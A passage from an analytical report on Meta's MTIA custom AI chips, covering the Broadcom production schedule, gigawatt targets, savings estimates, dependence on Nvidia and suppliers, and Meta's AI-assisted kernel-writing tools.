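| MTIA 500 | Astrid (inferred) | No reports of testing | Deployment in 2027 |

Meta will have to move faster with Arke than it did with Iris. If Iris is MTIA 400, about six months passed between the end of its laboratory tests and the planned start of manufacturing. If Arke finished testing in October 2026 and then waited as long, manufacturing would start in April 2027, and few chips would be in data centres by the end of June. Meta has not explained the gap for Iris, which may have had causes that don't apply to Arke, such as a shortage of memory or packaging capacity.

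The schedule also has almost no room for a serious design error, which would require another tape-out and could use up most of the six months between generations. Tan said in September that Broadcom consistently gets Google's TPUs from product definition to production without a second tape-out, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Broadcom would have to do the same for MTIA, whose designs have changed a lot from one generation to the next.

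### Three gigawatts by the end of 2028

Tan repeated the figure for Meta on that 2 September call. He said Broadcom would deliver three generations of MTIA between then and the end of 2027, and had "line of sight" to deploying 3 gigawatts across them through 2028. The three generations match MTIA 400, 450 and 500, so Broadcom was still following the plan Meta had published in March.

"Line of sight" means that Tan could see how Broadcom would reach the figure, not that Meta had ordered it all. He used the same phrase for most of the 2028 figures, including those for Anthropic and OpenAI, so it was not a sign of particular doubt about Meta.

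Tan said in March that Meta was aiming for "multiple gigawatts" in 2027 and beyond. Whether 3 gigawatts is a step down depends on what he meant. Some listeners may have understood that Meta would install several gigawatts in 2027 alone. The June delivery date makes that very unlikely, because Broadcom won't start on the first gigawatt until the middle of the year at the earliest. But if Tan meant several gigawatts spread over 2027 and later years, 3 gigawatts is consistent with his remark, though at the low end.

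Three gigawatts by the end of 2028 would still require a much higher rate of production than MTIA has had so far. If deliveries start in July 2027, Broadcom has six quarters:

3 gigawatts ÷ 6 quarters = 0.5 gigawatts per quarter

At about 392,000 MTIA 500s per gigawatt, Broadcom would have to deliver almost 200,000 of these large chips every quarter. Meta took years to put its first few hundred thousand MTIA chips into production, and most of those were probably small. The required rate is a little lower if the 3 gigawatts include MTIA 400s that Broadcom delivers before July 2027.

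### Meta's rank among Broadcom's customers

Broadcom had six customers for custom accelerators, and on the September call Tan went through the plans of four of them:

| Customer | Chip | Tan's figures in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google's TPU | 1 gigawatt in 2026, 5 in 2027 and 10 more in 2028 |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño and its successor | 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 and more than 5 in 2028 |
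| Google | TPU | Tens of billions of dollars a year, with no figure in gigawatts |
| Meta | MTIA | 3 gigawatts through 2028 |

Tan expected Anthropic to be Broadcom's largest XPU customer in both 2027 and 2028, and OpenAI to be the second largest in 2028. Meta is third or fourth, depending on how much Google buys. Analysts counted roughly 30 gigawatts for the two years. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta account for about 24 of them, which leaves around 6 for Google and the two customers Tan did not name.

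Google is probably ahead of Meta, but the two could be close. If Google spent $40 billion a year at $25 billion per gigawatt, it would get 3.2 gigawatts over two years. Meta ranks low among Broadcom's customers, but industry sources told Liu in July that its total purchases of AI chips could soon catch up with those of Google or Amazon.

Meta's figure stayed the same between June and September, while Tan raised his forecast for Broadcom's overall AI revenue in the 2027 financial year from more than $100 billion to about $115 billion. In June he also spoke of another 5 gigawatts for Anthropic beginning in 2027, and in September he added 10 more for 2028.

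OpenAI's first chip also progressed quickly. In June Tan expected production late in 2026, but Broadcom had already shipped some of the chips by 2 August, the end of its third quarter. OpenAI, which began making custom chips years after Meta, expects to deploy more than a gigawatt of its first design in 2027.

Meta's advantage as a customer is that it can pay for the hardware itself. Broadcom has set up a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to fund more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. Thuener, Broadcom's finance chief, said this would bridge the gap between those two companies' current cash flow and the large sums they have to spend in advance. Broadcom may also guarantee part of the hardware's later value and would then lose money if the chips were worth less than expected, a risk Thuener considered low. Tan did not mention any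 such arrangement for Meta, so its 3 gigawatts, though a smaller source of revenue for Broadcom, are probably a safer one.

### Limits on supply and on sites

Broadcom (2026) reported revenue of $29.6 billion for the quarter, up 86% from a year earlier, including $16.7 billion from AI chips and networking. Its shares still fell almost 2% in late trading. SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026) attributed this to a revenue forecast of $34.8 billion for the next quarter, slightly below the $35.03 billion analysts had expected.

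Tan gave two reasons why Broadcom could not promise more, the first of which was its own supply. In June he had said that the company was comfortable with its supply of silicon and HBM for 2026 and 2027, and that customers' long lead times were not due to a shortage of Broadcom's components. By September it had secured enough supply for $115 billion of AI revenue in 2027, but demand exceeded that. One bottleneck was substrates, which connect a packaged chip to its circuit board. Broadcom expected a plant in Singapore to ease this during its 2027 financial year, according to Millward.

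The second was whether customers would have finished sites for the chips. Broadcom can book the revenue for an accelerator months before the customer switches it on, so Tan's revenue forecasts do not show how much computing power will be in use. A shortage of ordinary server memory, which customers buy from other suppliers, could also delay them.

Both limits could affect Meta, which has to share Broadcom's supply with customers that plan to buy far more. Meta is somewhat better prepared on sites because its MTIA 400 racks can go into older data centres without new plumbing, although those buildings still need enough electricity. The agreement with Samsung should help with memory. Meta also has to find space and power for Nvidia and AMD hardware during the same months, and a late building would delay whichever chips Meta planned to put there.

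### Autumn: shipments without confirmation

Tan's most immediate promise was for the quarter from 3 August to about 1 November. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, he said, "For Meta, we expect production shipments of their custom MTIA accelerator," and described the chip as optimised for "inference and recommendation at scale". That description fits MTIA 400, the general chip of the four, better than MTIA 300, which is mainly for training.

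The promise is hard to reconcile with the July memo. If TSMC began making Iris only in September, it had at most two months to produce finished chips before Broadcom's quarter ended, and advanced chips usually take longer. TSMC may have started a smaller batch earlier in the summer and planned full production for September. Tan could also have meant the first few thousand chips rather than a large delivery.

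It also seems to conflict with Tan's statement in June that deliveries of the first gigawatt would start in the second half of 2027. The most likely explanation is that the autumn shipments belong to a separate, earlier order. Meta was already paying Broadcom $2.3 billion a year before the April agreement, and it would also need chips from outside the gigawatt order to deploy MTIA 450 early in 2027. If so, some of the new chips will arrive before the "first phase" that Meta announced in April.

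By early December, Meta had not announced the start of Iris production and Broadcom had not reported the shipments, so there was no public sign that either had happened on time. *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026), a guide for the advertising industry published on 11 October, still described the MTIA family as chips for the ranking and recommendation models behind Meta's advertisements and feeds.

The lack of news is only weak evidence of a delay. Meta rarely announces when a chip enters production. It revealed that MTIA 300 had entered production only when it published the plan for all four chips. Iris could have been in production for three months without either company mentioning it.

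Broadcom is due to publish its results for the quarter on 9 December, according to SmartArena's *Výsledky Broadcomu za štvrtý štvrťrok a fiškálny rok 2026*. Investors will not be able to tell from its total AI revenue whether the MTIA chips shipped, because orders from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are large enough to hide a missing delivery to Meta. They will have to wait for Tan to mention the chips, or ask about them on the call.

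## Whether the deal makes Meta less dependent on Nvidia

*Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Meta's chips as a "push away from Nvidia", as reports on them often do. That could mean that MTIA replaces GPUs Meta would otherwise buy, that it lowers Meta's costs, or that it helps Meta bargain with its suppliers. MTIA will probably provide less than a fifth of the computing power Meta adds in 2027, and little or none of what Meta needs to train its largest models. It should save money, though perhaps much less than the $8.5 billion one bank estimated for 2027. It plausibly helps Meta bargain too, but outsiders can't measure how much because the prices Nvidia charges Meta are private.

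### How many GPUs MTIA could replace

Broadcom expects to deploy 3 gigawatts of MTIA by the end of 2028, and Meta's target for all its computing in 2027 is 14 gigawatts. The first figure is 21% of the second, but they are for different years. If Meta added another 7 gigawatts in 2028, MTIA's share would be 14%.

The two figures may also measure different things. Broadcom counts only hardware built around its own chips, while Meta's total may include rented data centres. Profit's *Meta to begin production of in house AI chip in September* (2026) reports, from Meta's July memo, that Meta added 1 gigawatt in the first half of 2026 and expected to deploy 5.5 more by the end of the year. Those 6.5 gigawatts are nearly all of Meta's 7-gigawatt figure for 2026, so that figure may cover mostly new hardware after all, although Meta's 2026 budget could not pay for that much. If the 14 gigawatts for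 2027 are also new, Meta's total would pass 20 gigawatts and MTIA's share would be smaller.

Comparing additions within a single year is safer. Bank of America expected Meta to deploy 5 to 6 gigawatts of company-owned capacity in 2027 (Duprey, 2026, *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027*). The first gigawatt of MTIA would be 17% to 20% of that if it all arrived during the year, and 8% to 10% if only half did. The lower range is more likely because deliveries start in the second half of 2027 on Tan's schedule.

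Yee Jiun Song, Meta's vice-president of engineering, described a faster schedule in September. Song said Meta had committed to deploying more than 1 gigawatt of its own chips over the next 12 months, according to 杨's *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. That figure may include MTIA 400s from an earlier order.

Meta's orders from other chipmakers are at least as large as the Broadcom deal. Meta has a binding commitment to buy the first gigawatt from AMD, and Nvidia is to supply "millions" of processors. If two million of those are GPUs that draw an assumed 1,000 watts each, they would need about 3 gigawatts, including an extra 50% for other equipment. MTIA is therefore likely to slow the growth of Meta's GPU purchases without reducing them. Nvidia's sales to Meta could rise even if its share of Meta's computing falls.

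### Work that still needs GPUs

Meta still uses MTIA mainly for ranking and recommendation. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper from Meta, reports that the company's ad ranking runs hundreds of trillions of inferences a day in data centres that use hundreds of megawatts. Some of that work already runs on MTIA, and moving the rest would free less than a gigawatt of other hardware. Moving post ranking and the training of ranking models would free more, but Meta would also have to move language models to MTIA to replace several gigawatts of GPUs.

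Meta has tested MTIA with language models such as Llama, but it has not reported using the chips regularly for them. MTIA 450 and 500 are meant to run such models regularly. According to *Meta’s New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026), they are for general inference rather than services that need extremely fast responses. Meta may therefore keep buying other hardware for some inference too.

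Meta's own chips fall furthest short in training large models. Between July and September 2026, Meta launched Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model" in the company's third-quarter results (Meta, 2026). The only MTIA chip known to be in production for training was MTIA 300, which Meta designed for recommendation models, so Meta almost certainly trained Muse Wonder on GPUs or rented TPUs.

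Song confirmed in September that Meta had cancelled Olympus, a chip meant for both training and inference. Song said cost was one of the main reasons, and that if combining the two jobs made a chip about 30% more expensive, the increase would be unacceptable across several gigawatts. Earlier reports had blamed the design and unfinished software. Both explanations may be true, but Song's reflects better on Meta's engineers. It also implies that Meta chose to leave its largest training jobs to other companies' hardware for now.

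The replacement, Phoebe, may not go to the factory until 2028. Producing it would probably take until 2029, the last year covered by the plans with Broadcom. For most of that period, Meta will need chips from Nvidia, AMD or Google for this work.

Nvidia's position is stronger than you would expect from the number of suppliers. Ma and colleagues wrote that TBD Lab, a Meta group that works on language models, strongly preferred Nvidia's Rubin GPUs to the cut-down AMD chip that Meta had chosen. Ma and colleagues were openly campaigning for Meta to change its AMD order, but the preference is plausible because the AMD chip has reduced memory.

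### The $8.5 billion estimate

In September, Duprey reported a Bank of America estimate that Meta could save about $8.5 billion in 2027 by using MTIA instead of buying other companies' chips. A summary above the article says Meta "targets" this saving, but the article attributes the figure to the bank.

The bank assumed that Meta would spend about $200 billion on its 5 to 6 gigawatts, that chips would make up 60% of the cost, and that MTIA would be about 40% cheaper than the alternatives. Duprey wrote that multiplying these assumptions gives the $8.5 billion, but it doesn't:

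$200 billion × 60% × 40% = $48 billion

Meta would save $48 billion only if every chip were an MTIA. A saving of $8.5 billion implies that MTIA replaces about 18% of the chip spending:

$8.5 billion ÷ $48 billion ≈ 18%

Eighteen per cent of 5 to 6 gigawatts is about 1 gigawatt, so the bank probably assumed that the whole first gigawatt would arrive in 2027.

The 40% discount is also open to question. By the bank's figures, bought chips cost about $21.8 billion per gigawatt ($120 billion divided by 5.5), so a 40% discount would put MTIA at about $13.1 billion. Tan's price of $20 billion to $30 billion is higher, but it includes networking. The midpoint of that range, less 30% for networking, is $17.5 billion, which would make MTIA only about 20% cheaper than bought chips.

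| MTIA's discount | Saving if 1 gigawatt arrives in 2027 | Saving if half a gigawatt arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, as the bank assumed | $8.5 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 20%, based on Tan's price | $4.3 billion | $2.1 billion |

The bank's estimate could also be too low. Nvidia's newest systems cost about $40 billion per gigawatt, $15 billion more than the middle of Tan's range. If MTIA replaced those systems and did as much work per watt, Meta could save well over $8.5 billion, even after allowing for the extra equipment included in Nvidia's price. Song said Meta's chips ran AI models more efficiently than the products Nvidia was then shipping, but MTIA 450 will have to compete with Nvidia's 2027 GPUs.

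The bank's 40% figure is close to the 44% lower cost of ownership that Meta measured for MTIA 200. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) repeats the 44% but cites the original measurement, so it is not a second test. MTIA 200 was cheap partly because it used LPDDR memory. MTIA 450 needs HBM, and its discount could shrink as Meta's chips become more like GPUs.

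Even the full $8.5 billion is only about 4% of the $200 billion. It would affect Meta's profits gradually, because companies spread the cost of hardware over the years they use it. Spread over an assumed five years, it would add $1.7 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's costs rose 68% to $51.6 billion and its operating profit fell 37% to $13.0 billion.

### Design costs and changing models

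Taking a chip from design to manufacturing can cost billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg. Duprey does not say whether the bank's 40% figure accounts for this cost.

If one MTIA generation costs $2 billion to develop, Meta would recover that at the bank's discount after deploying about 0.24 gigawatts, or roughly 100,000 chips. At a 20% discount, it would need about 200,000 chips. The first gigawatt is large enough to cover either number, but Meta will probably divide it between MTIA 450 and 500, which each have their own design costs. Releasing a new chip every six months means Meta pays for more designs and buys fewer chips of each, though reusing chiplets offsets some of the added cost.

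The savings estimate also leaves out failed projects. Meta spent more than $2.5 billion on Rivos, whose technology was meant for Olympus. That is almost 30% of the bank's projected saving for 2027.

Song told Bloomberg that Meta cuts costs by leaving out features it doesn't need. But its models may need those features by the time the chip is in use. Meta's ranking models have already changed. According to *KernelEvolve*, a typical late-stage ranking model performs 0.2 billion to 2 billion operations per request, while newer ones that analyse a user's history with the same kind of network as a language model need about 80 billion. At its peak 16-bit speed, an MTIA 200 could handle about 88,000 requests a second at 2 billion operations each, but only 2,200 at 80 billion.

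A short working life could cancel the whole discount. An MTIA that costs 40% less than a GPU but is useful for three years instead of five costs the same per year:

60% of the GPU's price ÷ 3 years = 20% a year

100% of the GPU's price ÷ 5 years = 20% a year

Meta can move an ageing GPU to many other jobs, or rent it to another company. It has fewer uses for an old MTIA.

### Moving a model between GPUs and MTIA

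Switching chips also requires new software. An AI model is a series of operators, such as matrix multiplication or sorting. Each operator needs a kernel, a small program that carries it out on a particular chip. Programmers have spent many years writing kernels for Nvidia's CUDA, which is one reason customers find it hard to leave Nvidia.

Meta's engineers write their models in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework that originated at Meta. The same model can then run on a GPU or an MTIA chip, as Meta describes:

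1. A PyTorch tool records the model's operators and the order in which they run.
2. A compiler combines operators where it can, which reduces trips to memory, and writes kernels for them in Triton, a programming language that works with several makes of chip.
3. Triton's own compiler translates each kernel into instructions for an Nvidia GPU, an AMD GPU or the RISC-V cores in MTIA.

For language models, Meta also uses vLLM, an open-source program that groups users' requests and runs them efficiently. A plug-in replaces vLLM's most important operators, including attention, with versions for MTIA.

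Meta says engineers don't have to rewrite a model for MTIA, and that it runs production models on GPUs and MTIA at the same time. An early test of MTIA 450 supports this. Abdullahi, citing Bloomberg, reported that Meta received the first 12 chips from TSMC on 1 September and immediately ran its own models and models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba on them. Performance was within 2% to 3% of Meta's simulations. Abdullahi didn't report how fast the models ran compared with a GPU, and Song expected several more months of debugging and tuning.

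*KernelEvolve*, however, describes how hard it is to make software run fast on different chips. A kernel that runs fast on one chip may run slowly on another, because the chips arrange their memory and processing units differently. An expert needs two to eight weeks to tune a kernel for one platform, and Meta needs thousands of kernels. New hardware every 12 to 18 months makes much of that work obsolete. MTIA's six-month schedule could make this worse, although its later generations share many features.

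A single missing kernel can prevent a whole model from running on a chip. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operators just to prepare their input data. If MTIA lacks a kernel for one of these, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate CPU servers and send it over the network. In one production model, 99% of requests finished within 61 milliseconds when the sender prepared the data, and within 97 milliseconds when a separate group of CPU servers did. The limit for serving advertisements is about 100 milliseconds.

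Even so, Meta has already reduced its reliance on Nvidia's software. It has over 8,000 Triton kernels, more than it has in CUDA, and the number of CUDA kernels has stopped growing. This makes it easier to move work to AMD chips as well as to MTIA.

### AI systems that write the kernels

Meta has built two AI systems to reduce the work of writing kernels. KernelEvolve, which gave the paper its name, mainly tries to make kernels fast. A language model (Anthropic's Claude 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 or one of Meta's own) writes a kernel in Triton, and the system tests its results against the standard PyTorch version. A correct kernel gets a score:

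score = running time of the PyTorch version ÷ running time of the new kernel

A kernel that produces a wrong answer scores zero. The system then chooses promising kernels and prompts the language model to improve them, supplying measurements of where each one loses time. It also gives the model notes on MTIA's hardware, because language models' training data contains little or nothing about a private chip.

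Meta tested the system on 160 common operators for Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and MTIA, and all 480 combinations gave correct results. The work took hours instead of weeks. In production, the kernels were 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions, and the largest gain was on MTIA.

The 17-fold gain applies to one kernel, so it is a poor guide to how much faster a complete model would run. If that kernel took up 5% of a model's running time, the model would finish only 4.7% sooner. The gain is also measured against code that PyTorch provides or generates automatically, which an expert could often improve too.

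The other system, TritorX, is designed to cover as many operators as possible. Hammond and colleagues gave an open language model the standard description of each operator and three example kernels. The system checked the code, compiled it, ran it on an MTIA chip and sent any errors back to the model for another try. One check stopped the model from calling an existing operator instead of writing its own.

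TritorX produced working kernels for 481 of 568 operators, or 84.7%, and these passed more than 20,000 tests. The engineers had first removed 61 operators from the list, mostly because MTIA could not run them or the results were hard to check. The 84.7% combines many runs, and a single run with the better of two language models covered 72%. The system finished 95% of a run in two hours on 200 MTIA chips.

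TritorX had similar coverage on complete models, writing 80% to 87% of the kernels needed to train four models, including two of Meta's own recommendation models. If one missing kernel can block a model, engineers still have to write the remaining 13% to 20% before the model can run entirely on MTIA. Hammond and colleagues also left speed for later work, so some of the finished kernels may be too slow for production.

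TritorX may be most useful before a chip exists, when finding a missing feature is much cheaper than after tape-out. In a simulation of a future MTIA generation, it covered 73% of the operators, and the engineers passed the failures to the chip's designers.

Both systems weaken one of Nvidia's main advantages, the amount of software that already works on its GPUs. They used language models from 2025, so their success rates would probably be higher with the stronger models available now. But Nvidia's customers can use similar tools to write better GPU kernels, and AMD benefits as much as Meta does.

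### Bargaining with Nvidia

Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said in July that the company's custom chips would provide "long term strategic flexibility and supply chain leverage", according to Duprey. Meta could gain this leverage even if it used fewer MTIA chips than planned, as long as Nvidia believed that Meta could take its business elsewhere. If Meta spent $50 billion on Nvidia hardware (an assumed figure), a 5% discount would save it $2.5 billion, which is more than the lowest saving in the table above.

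MBI Deep Dives' *Meta's Chip Resilience* argues that Meta is in a better position than cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Those companies rent computers to outside developers, many of whom use CUDA and insist on Nvidia GPUs. Meta mostly runs its own models, so it can choose whichever chip is cheapest.

This advantage may not last. Ma and colleagues wrote in July that Meta was preparing to sell computing power to outside customers. Meta would then have the same problem as the cloud companies, and MTIA would be harder to rent out than a GPU because few outside developers have used it.

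Meta's threat to buy elsewhere is also stronger for some kinds of work than for others. It is credible for recommendation models, which already run on MTIA. For language-model inference, the threat depends on MTIA 450, which was months from deployment when Meta signed its February agreement with Nvidia. For training large models, AMD and Google are better alternatives to Nvidia than MTIA is. Nvidia can also find other buyers while AI chips are scarce, which limits the concessions any customer can demand.

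Meta got very good terms in its AMD agreement, including a warrant for cheap shares. But OpenAI apparently got the same terms before its own chip was in production, so MTIA was probably not the main reason Meta got them.

Meta's frequent changes of plan may have hurt its position with suppliers. Ma and colleagues reported that suppliers lost trust when Meta cancelled designs they had won, and that some were giving priority to Amazon or Google. A supplier that doubts an order will last has less reason to offer a low price or reserve scarce parts.

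### Dependence on Broadcom, TSMC and memory makers

The main objection to the case for MTIA is that Meta is trading one dependence for several others. It needs Broadcom to help design the chips, TSMC to make them and a few memory companies to supply the HBM. Song acknowledged in September that the chips relied heavily on HBM and that TSMC was still increasing production.

Nvidia's GPUs also depend on TSMC and HBM, so Meta was already exposed to a shortage or a price rise when it bought from Nvidia. MTIA does not remove that risk, but it gives Meta access to Broadcom's share of TSMC's packaging capacity as well as Nvidia's.

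The deal makes Meta dependent on Broadcom, which in one respect is worse than depending on Nvidia. If an Nvidia delivery is late, Meta can buy AMD GPUs or rent computing power. But no other company sells MTIA chips, and another company would need a long time to take over the design. Google also develops its TPUs with Broadcom, so a serious problem there could affect both MTIA and TPUs, two of Meta's three alternatives to Nvidia.

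Before this agreement, Meta added a tray with four Broadcom switches to its servers for Nvidia's H100, partly because engineers wanted the option of using other companies' network cards. But Meta's software still depended on Nvidia's version of a networking protocol, so the company was never likely to use them. Ma and colleagues concluded that Meta paid more and became more reliant on Broadcom without becoming less reliant on Nvidia's networking equipment.

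Buying Rivos gave Meta a possible way to do without Broadcom. Meta had first offered $800 million for FuriosaAI, a South Korean chip start-up, which refused. Rivos brought more than 400 employees. Meta has laid off around 30% of the Rivos engineers who joined, according to Ma and colleagues, and others have left. Meta is also keeping its existing chip architecture through a future MTIA 600. It could still build a team to replace Broadcom, but it is probably further from doing so than when it bought Rivos.

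### Work with MediaTek, Qualcomm and Arm

Meta's defenders can reply that it is also working with other chip companies. The evidence is strongest for Arm, because Meta (2026) announced that partnership itself. The two companies are developing several generations of data-centre CPUs, starting with the Arm AGI CPU. These may reduce Meta's need for Nvidia's Grace and Vera CPUs, but they cannot replace Nvidia's GPUs.

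The reports about Qualcomm are less well sourced. In *报道：联发科ASIC拿下谷歌以外“第二大客户”，预计为Meta*, 赵 treats an agreement between Meta and Qualcomm as settled and says it concerns CPUs, but quotes neither company. Liu named Qualcomm as a key partner, relying on unnamed industry sources. The relationship probably exists, but there is little sign that it includes an alternative to MTIA.

MediaTek matters most to the argument because it is the only one of the three reported to be working on AI accelerators, but the evidence for its role is also the weakest. 赵 relays a report from DIGITIMES, the Taiwanese technology newspaper for which Liu writes, that MediaTek has secured a second large customer for custom chips besides Google. The industry widely expects that customer to be Meta. Unnamed people in the supply chain said MediaTek and Meta were already working together, and that Meta's agreement with Broadcom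 had not interrupted the project. Several articles repeat the story, but they draw on the same newspaper and so add little independent evidence.

If the reports about MediaTek are right, Meta could eventually make Broadcom compete for each new generation. Meta would still need HBM, and it would still need TSMC, which MediaTek also uses. A project with Samsung might have given Meta more independence, since Samsung has its own chip factories and makes memory. Farooqui (2026), in *Meta reportedly ends custom chip development work with Samsung*, relayed Korean reports in June that Samsung had suspended work on a custom chip at Meta's request. The reason was unclear, and the sourcing is as thin as for the MediaTek reports.
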